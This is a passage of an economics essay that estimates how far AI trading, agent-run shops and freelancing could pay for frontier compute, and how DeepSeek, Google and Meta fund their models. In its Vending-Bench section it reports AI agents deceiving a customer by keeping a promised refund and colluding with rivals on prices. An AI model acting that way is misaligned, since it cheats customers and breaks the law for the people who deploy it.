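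The calculation is also too favourable in other ways. It counts price impact only once, but a trader who buys today usually has to sell later and move the price again. If the sale costs as much as the purchase, the most profitable order and the profit both fall to a quarter of their previous size, which reduces $9.3 billion to $2.3 billion. Brokerage fees and the cost of borrowing shares would reduce it further. The calculation also assumes that yesterday's orders don't affect today's prices, and that the edges in different shares are independent. The square-root law may not hold in the last row of the table, because few measurements cover orders as large as a ninth of the day's trading.

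The estimate covers only American shares, and a laboratory could earn more by trading in other markets too. The Bank for International Settlements counted about $3 trillion a day of spot currency trading in April 2025. Currencies move less than shares, perhaps 0.5% a day, so a system that was equally good at predicting their direction would have an edge of 0.125%. The formula then gives about $8.7 billion a year, nearly the same as for American shares. Equal skill is a stronger assumption for currencies, though, because only a few are heavily traded and many professionals study each one. If it also traded foreign shares, bonds and commodities, a system this good might earn several times $9 billion a year before the cost of selling again, which is about the scale on which Jane Street already operates.

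### Whether the edge would last

Price impact limits what a trader can earn from one prediction, and competition determines how long similar predictions stay profitable. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz gave the standard argument in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody would pay for research, and prices would stop reflecting new information. So some profit has to remain for traders who do the research. But as more of them learn the same thing, their trades move the price towards its correct level, and each earns less. In the model, traders keep buying the information until the profit from it just covers its cost.

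If AI makes research cheaper for everyone, the profit to be made from mispriced assets should shrink too. Profits do seem to shrink when a trading method becomes public. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tracked 97 patterns that academics had used to predict share returns. After publication, returns from these patterns were 58% lower than in the original studies. About 26 percentage points of that drop may have been due to statistical luck in the original studies, because returns were already that much lower in pre-publication data the studies hadn't used. The rest is consistent with traders reading the papers and competing the profit away.

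Something similar may have happened with language models. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang had a model read news headlines and judge whether each was good or bad for the company's shares. Trading on the answers would have been profitable before subtracting realistic trading costs. In later versions of the study, returns declined as use of such models spread.

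Grossman and Stiglitz describe traders who pay for information that is already available, but a very capable AI might produce information that nobody else has. For example, it might read every company filing in every language and notice that one supplier's trouble will soon reach forty of its customers. Competitors could not trade the profit away until they could do the same work. This is the best argument that trading profits could last, and it is plausible, since Renaissance kept its lead in roughly this way. But Renaissance kept its methods secret and did not rent them out, whereas an AI developer that sold access to its model would let competitors use the same abilities.

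Trading firms and hedge funds can usually buy access to the same models that an AI laboratory would use, and combine them with their own data and years of experience. They also build their own systems. The trading firm XTX Markets, for example, has just opened a data centre in Finland, according to Davies. To keep an advantage over these firms, a laboratory would probably have to withhold its best model from customers.

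Withholding its best model would be expensive for a laboratory that already sells a lot. The $9.3 billion of trading profit is only about 14% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic could easily lose more than that in sales by keeping its best model back for several months. A laboratory would lose less if it had few customers, or if it were so far ahead that even its second-best model outsold the competition.

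### Live tests of AI traders

Testing a language model's trading on past prices is unreliable because its training data may include what happened next. Live tests avoid this problem.

The best-known trial is Alpha Arena, which the AI company Nof1 started in October 2025. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures for about 17 days. They all received the same instructions and stream of market data, but no news, and could borrow to enlarge their positions. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 gained 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%. Bitcoin ended the period close to where it started, so holding it would have beaten four of the six. Together the models turned $60,000 into about $43,000.

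Luck could easily explain the winner's result. Bitcoin moves by about 2% on a typical day, so a model with no skill that held positions five times as large as its account would typically gain or lose about 2% × 5 × √17, or 41%, over 17 days. A gain of 22% is well within that range. If six such models traded independently, the chance that at least one would gain 22% or more is nearly nine in ten. Bad luck could also explain the losers' results, since a loss of 63% is only about one and a half times the typical size. The test still suggests that these models took risks that no professional firm would allow.

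Nof1 ran a second contest in US stocks for two weeks from late November 2025. A then-unreleased version of xAI's Grok reportedly made about 12% on average across four sets of rules, while the other models lost money on average. Using several sets of rules makes the result a little more impressive, but all four covered the same two weeks, so one good bet on the market could explain most of the gain.

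*LiveTradeBench* (2025), by Haofei Yu, Fenghai Li and Jiaxuan You, tested 21 models on managing simulated portfolios of American shares and prediction-market contracts for 50 days, using live prices. Models that ranked higher for general conversation did not earn more. This is evidence that better language models do not automatically make larger trading profits, though 50 days is a short period.

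The test length needed depends on a strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above that of cash, divided by the volatility of its yearly returns. It takes about (2 ÷ Sharpe ratio)² years to show that a return is more than two standard errors above zero. A strategy with a ratio of 1, which would please most fund managers, needs about four years, and one with a ratio of 2 needs about one year. A 17-day test would be long enough only if the ratio were above 9. Public contests that short therefore can't settle whether a model is a good trader unless its performance is exceptional.

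Forecasting tests give clearer results because they include hundreds of separate questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores the probabilities that models and people assign to future events by their average squared error, so lower is better. In October 2025, the best model scored 0.101, and a group of people with excellent forecasting records scored 0.081. Based on the trend, the institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. But to profit, a trader has to forecast better than the market price, which already combines the opinions of many good forecasters. Matching the best people would therefore be worth little if they, or others like them, are already trading.

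Laboratories have since replaced all of these models, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to what a laboratory could do now. The 2026 results of professional firms are weak, indirect evidence. Quant funds have a strong incentive to use the newest models but had a bad year, which suggests that access to those models was not enough to predict that year's markets. However, the funds differ in how much they rely on language models, and nobody knows how they would have done without them.

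### Capital for trading

A laboratory that trades needs money to trade with as well as money for compute. Citadel Securities ended 2025 with $21.8 billion of trading capital and earned 56 cents of revenue per dollar of capital that year. Virtu, a smaller market maker, had $3.4 billion and earned $704 million of adjusted trading income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Benzinga's *Virtu Finl Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). At that rate, Virtu would earn about 83 cents per dollar over a full year.

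At those rates, the laboratory would need between $85 billion and $126 billion of capital to earn $70.7 billion in trading revenue. To earn that much in profit, it would need about $285 billion if it did as well as Citadel Securities did in 2025. These estimates are probably low, because they assume that the last dollar of capital earns as much as the first, which price impact makes unlikely. Anthropic has about $250 billion, but it got most of that from investors and needs it for compute.

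A laboratory without investors would have to start small. If it began with $100 million and reinvested all its profits at Medallion's return of 66% a year, it would have $10 billion after nine years and $100 billion after nearly fourteen. By selling Claude, Anthropic increased its yearly revenue from about $0.4 billion to an annualized $68 billion in less than two years. Trading profits can fund a laboratory with much lower costs, as they did when the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer financed DeepSeek.

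Successful trading firms borrow to grow faster. Citadel Securities sold $1.5 billion of bonds in March 2026, Virtu raised $500 million of new debt, and Jane Street was preparing to issue $14.6 billion of bonds in August, mostly to replace older loans. An AI laboratory that borrowed its trading capital would still depend on outside funding, but for trading instead of compute.

Borrowing also makes losses more dangerous, because the lender can demand more cash at once (a margin call) when the trader's positions lose value. This happened in July 2026 to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI companies. Its portfolio fell 67% that month, and it had to sell many of its holdings to Citadel, a hedge fund and sister company of Citadel Securities. *Risk.net*'s award article *Hedge fund of the year* (2026) reports that Citadel later closed out an "unravelling AI bet" at a profit,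 almost certainly the one it bought from Situational Awareness. Forced sellers get worse prices than the square-root law predicts, because buyers know the sellers cannot wait.

Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade, after making roughly $55 billion in the first half of the year. It had invested in Situational Awareness and made losing bets on Asian shares. Hudson River had a milder downturn. Its revenue reached a record $11.4 billion in the second quarter, according to 东方财富网's *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元* (2026), but its nine-month total implies only about $3 billion to $4 billion for the third.

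A trading firm can get through a bad month by taking less risk and paying smaller bonuses, but a laboratory can't reduce its compute rent in the same way. Anthropic's compute contracts come to about $5.9 billion a month over the coming year. A laboratory with that rent that relied on trading income and had a July like Jane Street's would lose the equivalent of two and a half months' rent and still owe the next payment. To be safe, it would need a large cash reserve on top of its trading capital.

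## Income from AI agents working on the laboratory's own account

A laboratory could also put AI agents to work in ordinary business, as freelancers, software makers or shopkeepers, and keep what they earn. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Such work needs far less capital than trading, but the laboratory can't sell customers the compute that its agents use.

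### Selling the AI or using it

To earn more than Anthropic makes by serving customers, agents would have to bring in more than about $5.50 per dollar of compute, after paying for platform fees, refunds and any human staff. Anthropic earned $6.84 of revenue per dollar spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and marketing and partner fees took 19% of that revenue. Its revenue per dollar of total compute, $1.72 in the third quarter, is a less suitable comparison because it includes research compute, which the laboratory pays for however it uses the finished model.

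The threshold is lower for a laboratory with spare capacity. It may have to cut its prices for everyone to sell the extra compute. If usage rises by 2% for every 1% cut in price, each extra unit adds only half its price to revenue, and the threshold falls to about $2.80. If the machines would otherwise stand idle, almost any income is worth having. Anthropic was in the opposite position in 2026, when it was short of compute.

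Whether agents could earn that much depends partly on what customers now do with the AI. Suppose a small software firm charges a client $1,000 for a program and spends $50 on tokens to write it. The other $950 looks like money that the laboratory is missing. But the firm may spend $900 of it on finding the client, working out what the client wants, checking the program and fixing it later. The laboratory gains by taking over the job only if

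v − k > p

where v is what the client pays for the finished job, k is the cost of everything except compute, and p is what a customer would have paid for the tokens. In this example v is $1,000 and p is $50, so the laboratory has to keep k below $950.

A laboratory can profit from keeping its AI for its own use when customers use it badly. If most firms still have people redo work that an agent could finish, a laboratory that knows its model well could do the same jobs with a lower k. This advantage shrinks as customers learn to use the AI better.

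Strong competition between sellers of AI gives a laboratory little reason to keep its model for its own use, because it lowers the price of finished work as well as the price of access. If rivals sell similar models at little more than cost, selling access earns almost nothing. But anyone can then buy such a model and offer the same finished work, so the price of that work falls until it barely covers the tokens and other costs. A laboratory can earn more than this from its own agents only if its model is clearly better than its rivals' or its other costs are unusually low, and a clearly better model would also let it charge customers a high price for access.

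The laboratory's k may well be higher than its customers'. When an accountant uses Claude to prepare a tax return, the accountant normally answers to the client for mistakes. A laboratory that sold the finished return would take on that liability and need insurance and qualified people to sign the work. It would also lack local knowledge, such as which permits a shop needs or how a client's company really makes decisions. Clients would have to trust it with their files, even though it might also work for their competitors.

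A laboratory could lose even more by competing with its own customers. If customers who provide a tenth of Anthropic's revenue moved to a competitor, as the contract-review firm Spellbook partly did, Anthropic would lose $6.8 billion a year based on its third-quarter revenue, more than clients spend on the two best-known freelance websites combined.

### Shops with real money

The longest-running trial with real money began when Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock and set the prices. The shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded Claudius to sell tungsten cubes far below cost.

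Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase. Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and now had customer records, a web browser and a stock list showing what each item had cost. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

Anthropic thinks the checking procedures helped most. It also added a second agent as chief executive, which may have done more harm than good. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

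The second phase shows that an agent can run a simple shop and sell goods at a margin, but not that it can cover the full cost of its operation. Sales were very small. In one message, the shop's revenue target for the quarter was set at $15,000, when it had taken about $2,600 so far that quarter. Most customers were employees of the company running the trial. People also approved every purchase, delivered the goods and stocked the shelves, and paying them normal wages would probably have eliminated the profit.

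The trial also illustrates the liability problem. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. These mistakes were harmless in a lunchroom, but a laboratory with a million agents doing business would be liable for many like them.

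Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the system in their newsroom, with a starting balance of $1,000. Futurism reports that the AI bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. Anthropic had invited the reporters to try to trick it, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do with ordinary customers. But an agent selling to the public would also meet some people who try to trick it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help.

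Andon Labs began a harder test in April 2026. It leased a San Francisco shop for three years at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the shop Andon Market, picked its stock of books, candles and gifts, and hired the staff. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that people still signed the lease and helped with permits. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay.

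After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which cites the *New York Times*. Rent accounts for about $30,000 of that, and some of the rest was probably the one-time cost of fitting out the shop and buying its first stock. Luna, the AI agent running the shop, was also a lax manager. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close, and it took no action over 27 late arrivals. A September report by the local news site SFGate found no customers in the shop, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

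Many new shops run by people also lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs has no human-run shop for comparison. Its founders didn't expect large profits and opened the shop to find out where agents fail. The loss is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't run a profitable shop, but nothing in the trial suggests that this agent can.

Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a positive account of the first two weeks, but early sales at a café that has just been in the news are a poor guide to whether it can pay its rent.

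### Shops with simulated money

Simulations let researchers compare models under the same conditions. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to order stock, set prices and deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000.

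Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored $8,017, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 at $5,478 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The latest reported figure is $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, from Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models in that test ran competing machines, so the score may not be comparable with the earlier ones. The $11,182 is still less than a fifth of the human estimate.

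Some of the simulated profit came from conduct that would cause trouble in a real business. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and kept the money. In a version with competing machines, it agreed with a rival on the price of bottled water. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price in the August test and soon undercut it. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, and a laboratory whose agents did it would face fines and angry customers.

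Even with perfect play, this could not pay for frontier compute. If each machine earned $63,000, a laboratory would need about 1.1 million of them to cover the $70.7 billion that Anthropic's compute contracts require in the year to September 2027.

### Freelance projects

Freelance work suits agents better because they can do it entirely on a computer. In February 2025, OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark tested models on programming jobs from the freelance website Upwork, worth $1 million in total. The best-performing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed jobs worth about $400,000, though no client paid for its work.

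*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio and product design. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already finished, each with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's result. An agent receives the brief and the files. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The professionals charged an average of $633 per project, with a median of $200, and took an average of 29 hours.

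These earnings are also hypothetical. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. At the professionals' prices, that work was worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991.

The best score has since risen to 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the increase comes from a better test set-up. The spending limit was originally $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but the newest models could spend $50 or $150. They also had a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. Fable 5 still led the ranking in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the best agents could probably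 do more today.

These results allow a rough comparison between freelancing and selling tokens. The last column of the table shows the expected fee if clients pay only for acceptable work, which is the acceptance rate times the average price of $633.

| Model | Work accepted | Spending limit per project | Expected fee per project attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $53 |
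| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $40 |

An outsider who bought $150 of Fable 5's tokens for each project would lose money. Anthropic charges customers $150 for those tokens, but serving them costs it about $22, at its average of 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If Anthropic did the freelance work itself, it would keep about $78 per project. If it sold the tokens instead and spent the usual 19% on marketing and partner fees, it would keep about $99.

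Selling earns more in this example, but the result depends on how many tokens a project uses. Most projects finished below the limit, and if the average project used less than about $123 of tokens, freelancing would earn more. On this measure, the best agents may already be close to the point where keeping them earns more than selling, before counting the other costs in k.

Those costs are large. Clients on freelance websites usually choose someone before the work starts, and a freelancer who failed five out of six clients would soon stop getting work. Anthropic could pass the failed projects to human freelancers, but it would make no profit on them and would be running an agency in which people did most of the work.

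The laboratory would also need a way to tell which projects had failed. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for this purpose, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. A business that relied on the judge would deliver nearly two bad projects for every good one. Human evaluators are more reliable, and Mazeika and colleagues found that they needed only 11 minutes per project on average. But they could compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version, which a real business wouldn't have.

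The expected fees may also be too high, because the agents tested at launch mostly succeeded on cheaper projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money. If Fable 5's earnings fell short in the same proportion, its expected fee would be $48 instead of $100. Newer models may not favor cheaper projects in this way, since they do about as well on projects that took professionals a long time as on short ones.

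An agent would fail less often if it took only the kinds of jobs it does well, as a human freelancer can. The launch agents did best at audio editing, simple image design, report writing and code for interactive charts. But an agent that took only such jobs would compete for a smaller share of the market, and against everyone else with access to a similar model.

The index also leaves out much of what a freelancer does. It excludes work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, and agents don't have to find their own customers. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us*, Brand and Burnham (2026) say the tasks in this index and two similar benchmarks are so self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could do a whole job from start to finish.

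### Markets large enough to matter

Even flawless agents could not pay for frontier compute through freelance websites. Clients spent about $4 billion on Upwork in 2024 and about $1.1 billion on Fiverr, its best-known competitor. An agent business that won every job on both sites and had no other costs would cover about 26 days of Anthropic's $70.7 billion annual bill. If it could do only 15.8% of the work by value, it would cover four days. The Omegas in Tegmark's story met the same limit on Mechanical Turk. Internet crime would not cover the bill either, since the FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2024 counted $16.6 billion of reported losses, less than a quarter of what Anthropic owes.

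Much more freelance work takes place outside these websites. Upwork's survey, *Freelance Forward 2023*, put the annual earnings of all American freelancers at $1.27 trillion. That figure is based on self-reported income and includes the earnings of plumbers, drivers and others whose work an agent can't do.

The markets for software and professional services are large enough for AI agents' income to replace outside investment in frontier compute. In October 2025, the research firm Gartner forecast that the world would spend about $1.4 trillion on software and $1.9 trillion on IT services in 2026. In the United States alone, professional, scientific and technical services, which include law, accounting, consulting and engineering, contribute more than $2 trillion a year to the economy.

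The next table shows what share of each market an agent business would need to capture. If other costs are again 30% of revenue, the business would need $101 billion of revenue to cover Anthropic's bill and $244 billion to cover OpenAI's planned yearly average.

| Market | Yearly size | Share needed for Anthropic's bill | Share needed for OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork and Fiverr | about $5 billion | 20 times the market | 48 times the market |
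| Software, worldwide | about $1.4 trillion | 7% | 17% |
| IT services, worldwide | about $1.9 trillion | 5% | 13% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services, United States | over $2 trillion | about 5% | about 12% |

The last two markets overlap, because the American figure includes some IT services. Few companies have ever reached a 5% or 7% share of such markets. Accenture, one of the largest consulting and IT services firms, has nearly 780,000 employees and had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. An agent business would need almost one and a half times that revenue to pay Anthropic's bill.

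Such a business would need few employees to do the work, but it would still have to win contracts, meet local rules and persuade thousands of companies to rely on it. Anthropic reached a similar revenue in less than two years by selling access to Claude, largely because its customers already had clients, licences and staff. An agent business would have to build or buy these, so it would probably grow much more slowly.

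Software is somewhat different because a laboratory can write a program once and sell it many times, which spreads k over many buyers. This makes software the most promising of these businesses for a laboratory whose agents program well. But the same agents also make it cheap for others to write competing programs, unless the laboratory keeps the agents to itself and gives up the income from selling them.

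These shares all assume current prices, which cheap agents would push down. Mazeika and colleagues call this effect "autoflation" and measure it by how much the cost of completing their projects falls when AI does every project it can do for less than a person. It was close to zero when the benchmark launched. If competition between agents eventually halved the price of software and buyers used no more of it, Anthropic would need 14% of the market to cover its bill, instead of 7%.

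## Laboratories funded from inside

DeepSeek, Google and Meta all trained leading models for years using profits from another business with the same owner. Those profits came from trading shares or selling advertisements, not from AI agents working alone, but they paid for the same kind of chips. The companies' accounts give some idea of how much internal income a laboratory needs and how long its owners are willing to rely on it.

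### High-Flyer's money

DeepSeek is an AI laboratory in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund he had set up in 2015 with two university classmates. High-Flyer picks shares with machine-learning models. Liang has said the fund's research budget paid for DeepSeek's work.

High-Flyer managed more than 10 billion yuan in 2019 and passed 100 billion in 2021, according to 陳, in *創收近49億人民幣！梁文鋒旗下幻方量化2025收益率56.6%*. It then stopped taking new money from outsiders. The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* put its assets at more than 70 billion yuan, or about $10 billion, after a year when its funds returned an average of 56.6%. Li Minghong, an investment director at another Chinese fund company, estimated High-Flyer's 2025 revenue at more than $700 million, assuming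 that clients pay 1% of their assets each year and 20% of their gains.

The estimate is plausible. If 70 billion yuan was the total at the end of the year, the funds started with about 45 billion and gained 25 billion. A fifth of the gain is 5 billion yuan, and the yearly fee adds roughly half a billion, for a total of about $800 million.

High-Flyer's owners also keep the whole gain on their own money in the funds. Nobody outside the firm knows how much of the funds' money is theirs, but 徐 writes in *从梁文锋到王琛* that people in the industry have long thought it is a large share. If it was half, the owners made about $1.8 billion on their own money in 2025 and $400 million in fees on everyone else's. Much of the $1.8 billion would have been a paper gain on shares they still held. The gain also depended heavily on a rising market, because High-Flyer's funds now only buy shares and try to beat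 an index, and Chinese funds of that kind returned 35% on average that year.

In 2026 the income probably collapsed. All nine High-Flyer products with results on a Chinese fund-ranking site lost more than 20% in July, which left eight of them down for the year (李, *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负*, 2026). Many similar funds sold the same shares at once, and about nine in ten Chinese quant products lost money that month (虎嗅网, *到底是不是量化惹的祸？*, 2026). Six of High-Flyer's nine were still down for the year in October (中金在线, *下半年大幅回撤 量化巨头幻方旗下9只基金6只年内转亏*, 2026).

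Clients normally pay a performance fee only on new gains, so most of these products would have earned High-Flyer just the 1% annual fee. Recent estimates put its assets at 70 billion to 140 billion yuan, and a 1% fee on that would bring in $100 million to $200 million a year.

### One training run and the whole bill

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to the best American models at a reported cost of a few million dollars. The best-known figure is for V3, the model R1 is based on. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company reported that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that came to $5.576 million. The run used 2,048 chips, so it lasted about eight weeks. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

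DeepSeek said in the same report that the $5.576 million excluded its earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. At roughly $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $60 million, eleven times as much as the run.

High-Flyer was buying chips before DeepSeek existed. By its own account, it spent about 200 million yuan on a first cluster of 1,100 graphics chips, then about 1 billion yuan (some $150 million) on a second with around 10,000 Nvidia A100s. It bought the A100s before the United States restricted their export to China in October 2022. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips from the Nvidia generation after the A100 and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek has not confirmed these numbers, and they may be well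 off, but total spending must be far above $6 million.

陳 argues that High-Flyer's 2025 revenue, about $700 million, could pay for at least ten development efforts on the scale of DeepSeek's V3. It would pay for about 125 training runs at V3's reported cost, but less than half of what SemiAnalysis estimates DeepSeek's servers cost. Anthropic spent $700 million on compute every six or seven days in the third quarter of 2026.

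### DeepSeek's first outside investors

In June 2026 DeepSeek sold shares to outsiders for the first time. It raised about $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article published in Mint. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) puts the valuation at about $59 billion, including the new money. Liang, who runs the laboratory, supplied about $3 billion himself, so only the other $4.4 billion was outside investment. His $3 billion was about four times High-Flyer's estimated revenue for 2025, which suggests that it came from several years of profits or from gains on his own money in the funds.

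Most of the other investors, including the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, invested in DeepSeek through a limited partnership that Liang manages. They have no votes and must keep their stakes for five years. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, the one exception was an AI investment fund backed by the Chinese government, which invested directly and kept its votes. Its investment of about $150 million bought only about 0.25% of the company.

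DeepSeek started another funding round in July. It first sought 50 billion yuan, then 80 billion, and by October had raised about 100 billion, or $15 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* gives a valuation of 500 billion yuan before the new money. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* reported that Liang's stake fell from 81.65% to 67.4%. His stake shrank by roughly the share of the company that DeepSeek sold, so he probably put in little or nothing this time. After three years without outside investors, DeepSeek had raised about $19 billion from them in two rounds.

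### Why DeepSeek changed course

The cost of compute is the most convincing explanation. *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. It also cites an analyst who expects most leading Chinese models to grow to 5 trillion to 8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) by next year. The analyst believes DeepSeek's models have already passed 2 trillion, so spending on compute could rise severalfold. At Epoch AI's American price of $44 billion per gigawatt, even a 100-megawatt data centre would cost $4.4 billion, which is as much as outsiders invested in June and about six times what High-Flyer is thought to have earned in fees in an excellent year.

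Competition for staff probably played a part too. Luo Fuli, who worked on an earlier DeepSeek model, had moved to the phone maker Xiaomi by late 2025 to work on its MiMo models. Shares given as pay are worth more to an employee when outsiders have set a price for them, but a small sale is enough to set one. The sale discussed in April, of at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion, would have done so, though it wouldn't have paid for many data centres. The need to keep staff may explain why the talks began, but it can't explain why DeepSeek raised about 25 times as much two months later.

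American export controls are only an indirect reason for DeepSeek to sell shares, because they limit which chips it can buy and so raise its costs. DeepSeek needs more chips if the Chinese ones do less work than the Nvidia chips they replace, and engineers have to adapt its software. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei's chips, and the two companies have since worked together on programming tools for them, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters think DeepSeek also hopes to secure more Chinese computing power.

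Political ties explain who invested in DeepSeek better than they explain why it needed the money. The government-backed fund once planned to lead the June round but ended up with about 2% of it. If DeepSeek had sold shares mainly to please Beijing, it would presumably have sold the fund more. A political motive is more plausible for the October round, in which some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies, and state shareholders could be useful there.

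High-Flyer's losses can't have caused the June round, because they came in July. They may have made the next one larger.

Rather than try to earn more from customers, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4 Pro model permanent, which left its price for output text at about a thirty-fifth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5. Mint reported that some investors have pressed the company to find more ways to charge users. Investors can apply pressure even without votes, especially if the company wants to sell them more shares. Liang told the investors that he puts research ahead of short-term profit, and so far he has preferred selling shares to raising prices.

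### Advertising money at Google and Meta

Google and Meta had far larger incomes of their own. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $82.0 billion from advertising, according to Infobae's *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre* (2026). Advertising accounts for about 98% of Meta's revenue, according to Singh's *Meta set to raise $25 bn in its biggest-ever bond sale* (2025).

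The table compares the same quarter in three years, in billions of dollars. Meta's figures come from its own results, Meta (2026) and Meta (2025). Alphabet's come from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* and Expansión's *Alphabet supera los 100,000 mdd en un solo trimestre por primera vez* (2025). The 2024 figures for both companies come from their results for that year.

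| Third quarter | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2024 | 30.7 | 13.1 | 43% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | about 48 | about 24 | 50% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | 122% |
| Meta, 2024 | 24.7 | 9.2 | 37% |
| Meta, 2025 | 30.0 | 19.4 | 65% |
| Meta, 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | 106% |

In 2024 and 2025 Alphabet and Meta could each pay for all their data centres and still have billions of dollars left each quarter, but by the third quarter of 2026 neither could. Operating cash flow had grown since 2024 by more than a third at Alphabet and about a third at Meta, while capital expenditure had almost quadrupled at both. Alphabet expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion.

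The gap was still small. Meta would have covered its capital expenditure that quarter by spending 6% less, and Alphabet by spending 18% less. Alphabet's $9.1 billion gap included a $5.2 billion payment for a 2018 European fine. A parent company's legal costs can reduce the money available to its laboratory. Meta has agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle American lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, which it could otherwise have spent on chips.

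These figures also overstate what the two companies spend on their own models. Google rents much of its computing capacity to cloud customers, including Anthropic, and Meta uses AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Neither company publishes the cost of its laboratory separately. Google could very probably still pay for its own models from advertising profits if it built less for its cloud customers.

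Both companies raised far more than they needed to cover their cash shortfalls. In the third quarter Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion through notes and received $12.4 billion for new shares, together over four times its cash burn. It did so even though it ended the quarter with $265 billion in cash and securities, enough to last about seven years at that rate of burn. Alphabet had earlier increased its planned share offerings to $84.75 billion, according to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026).

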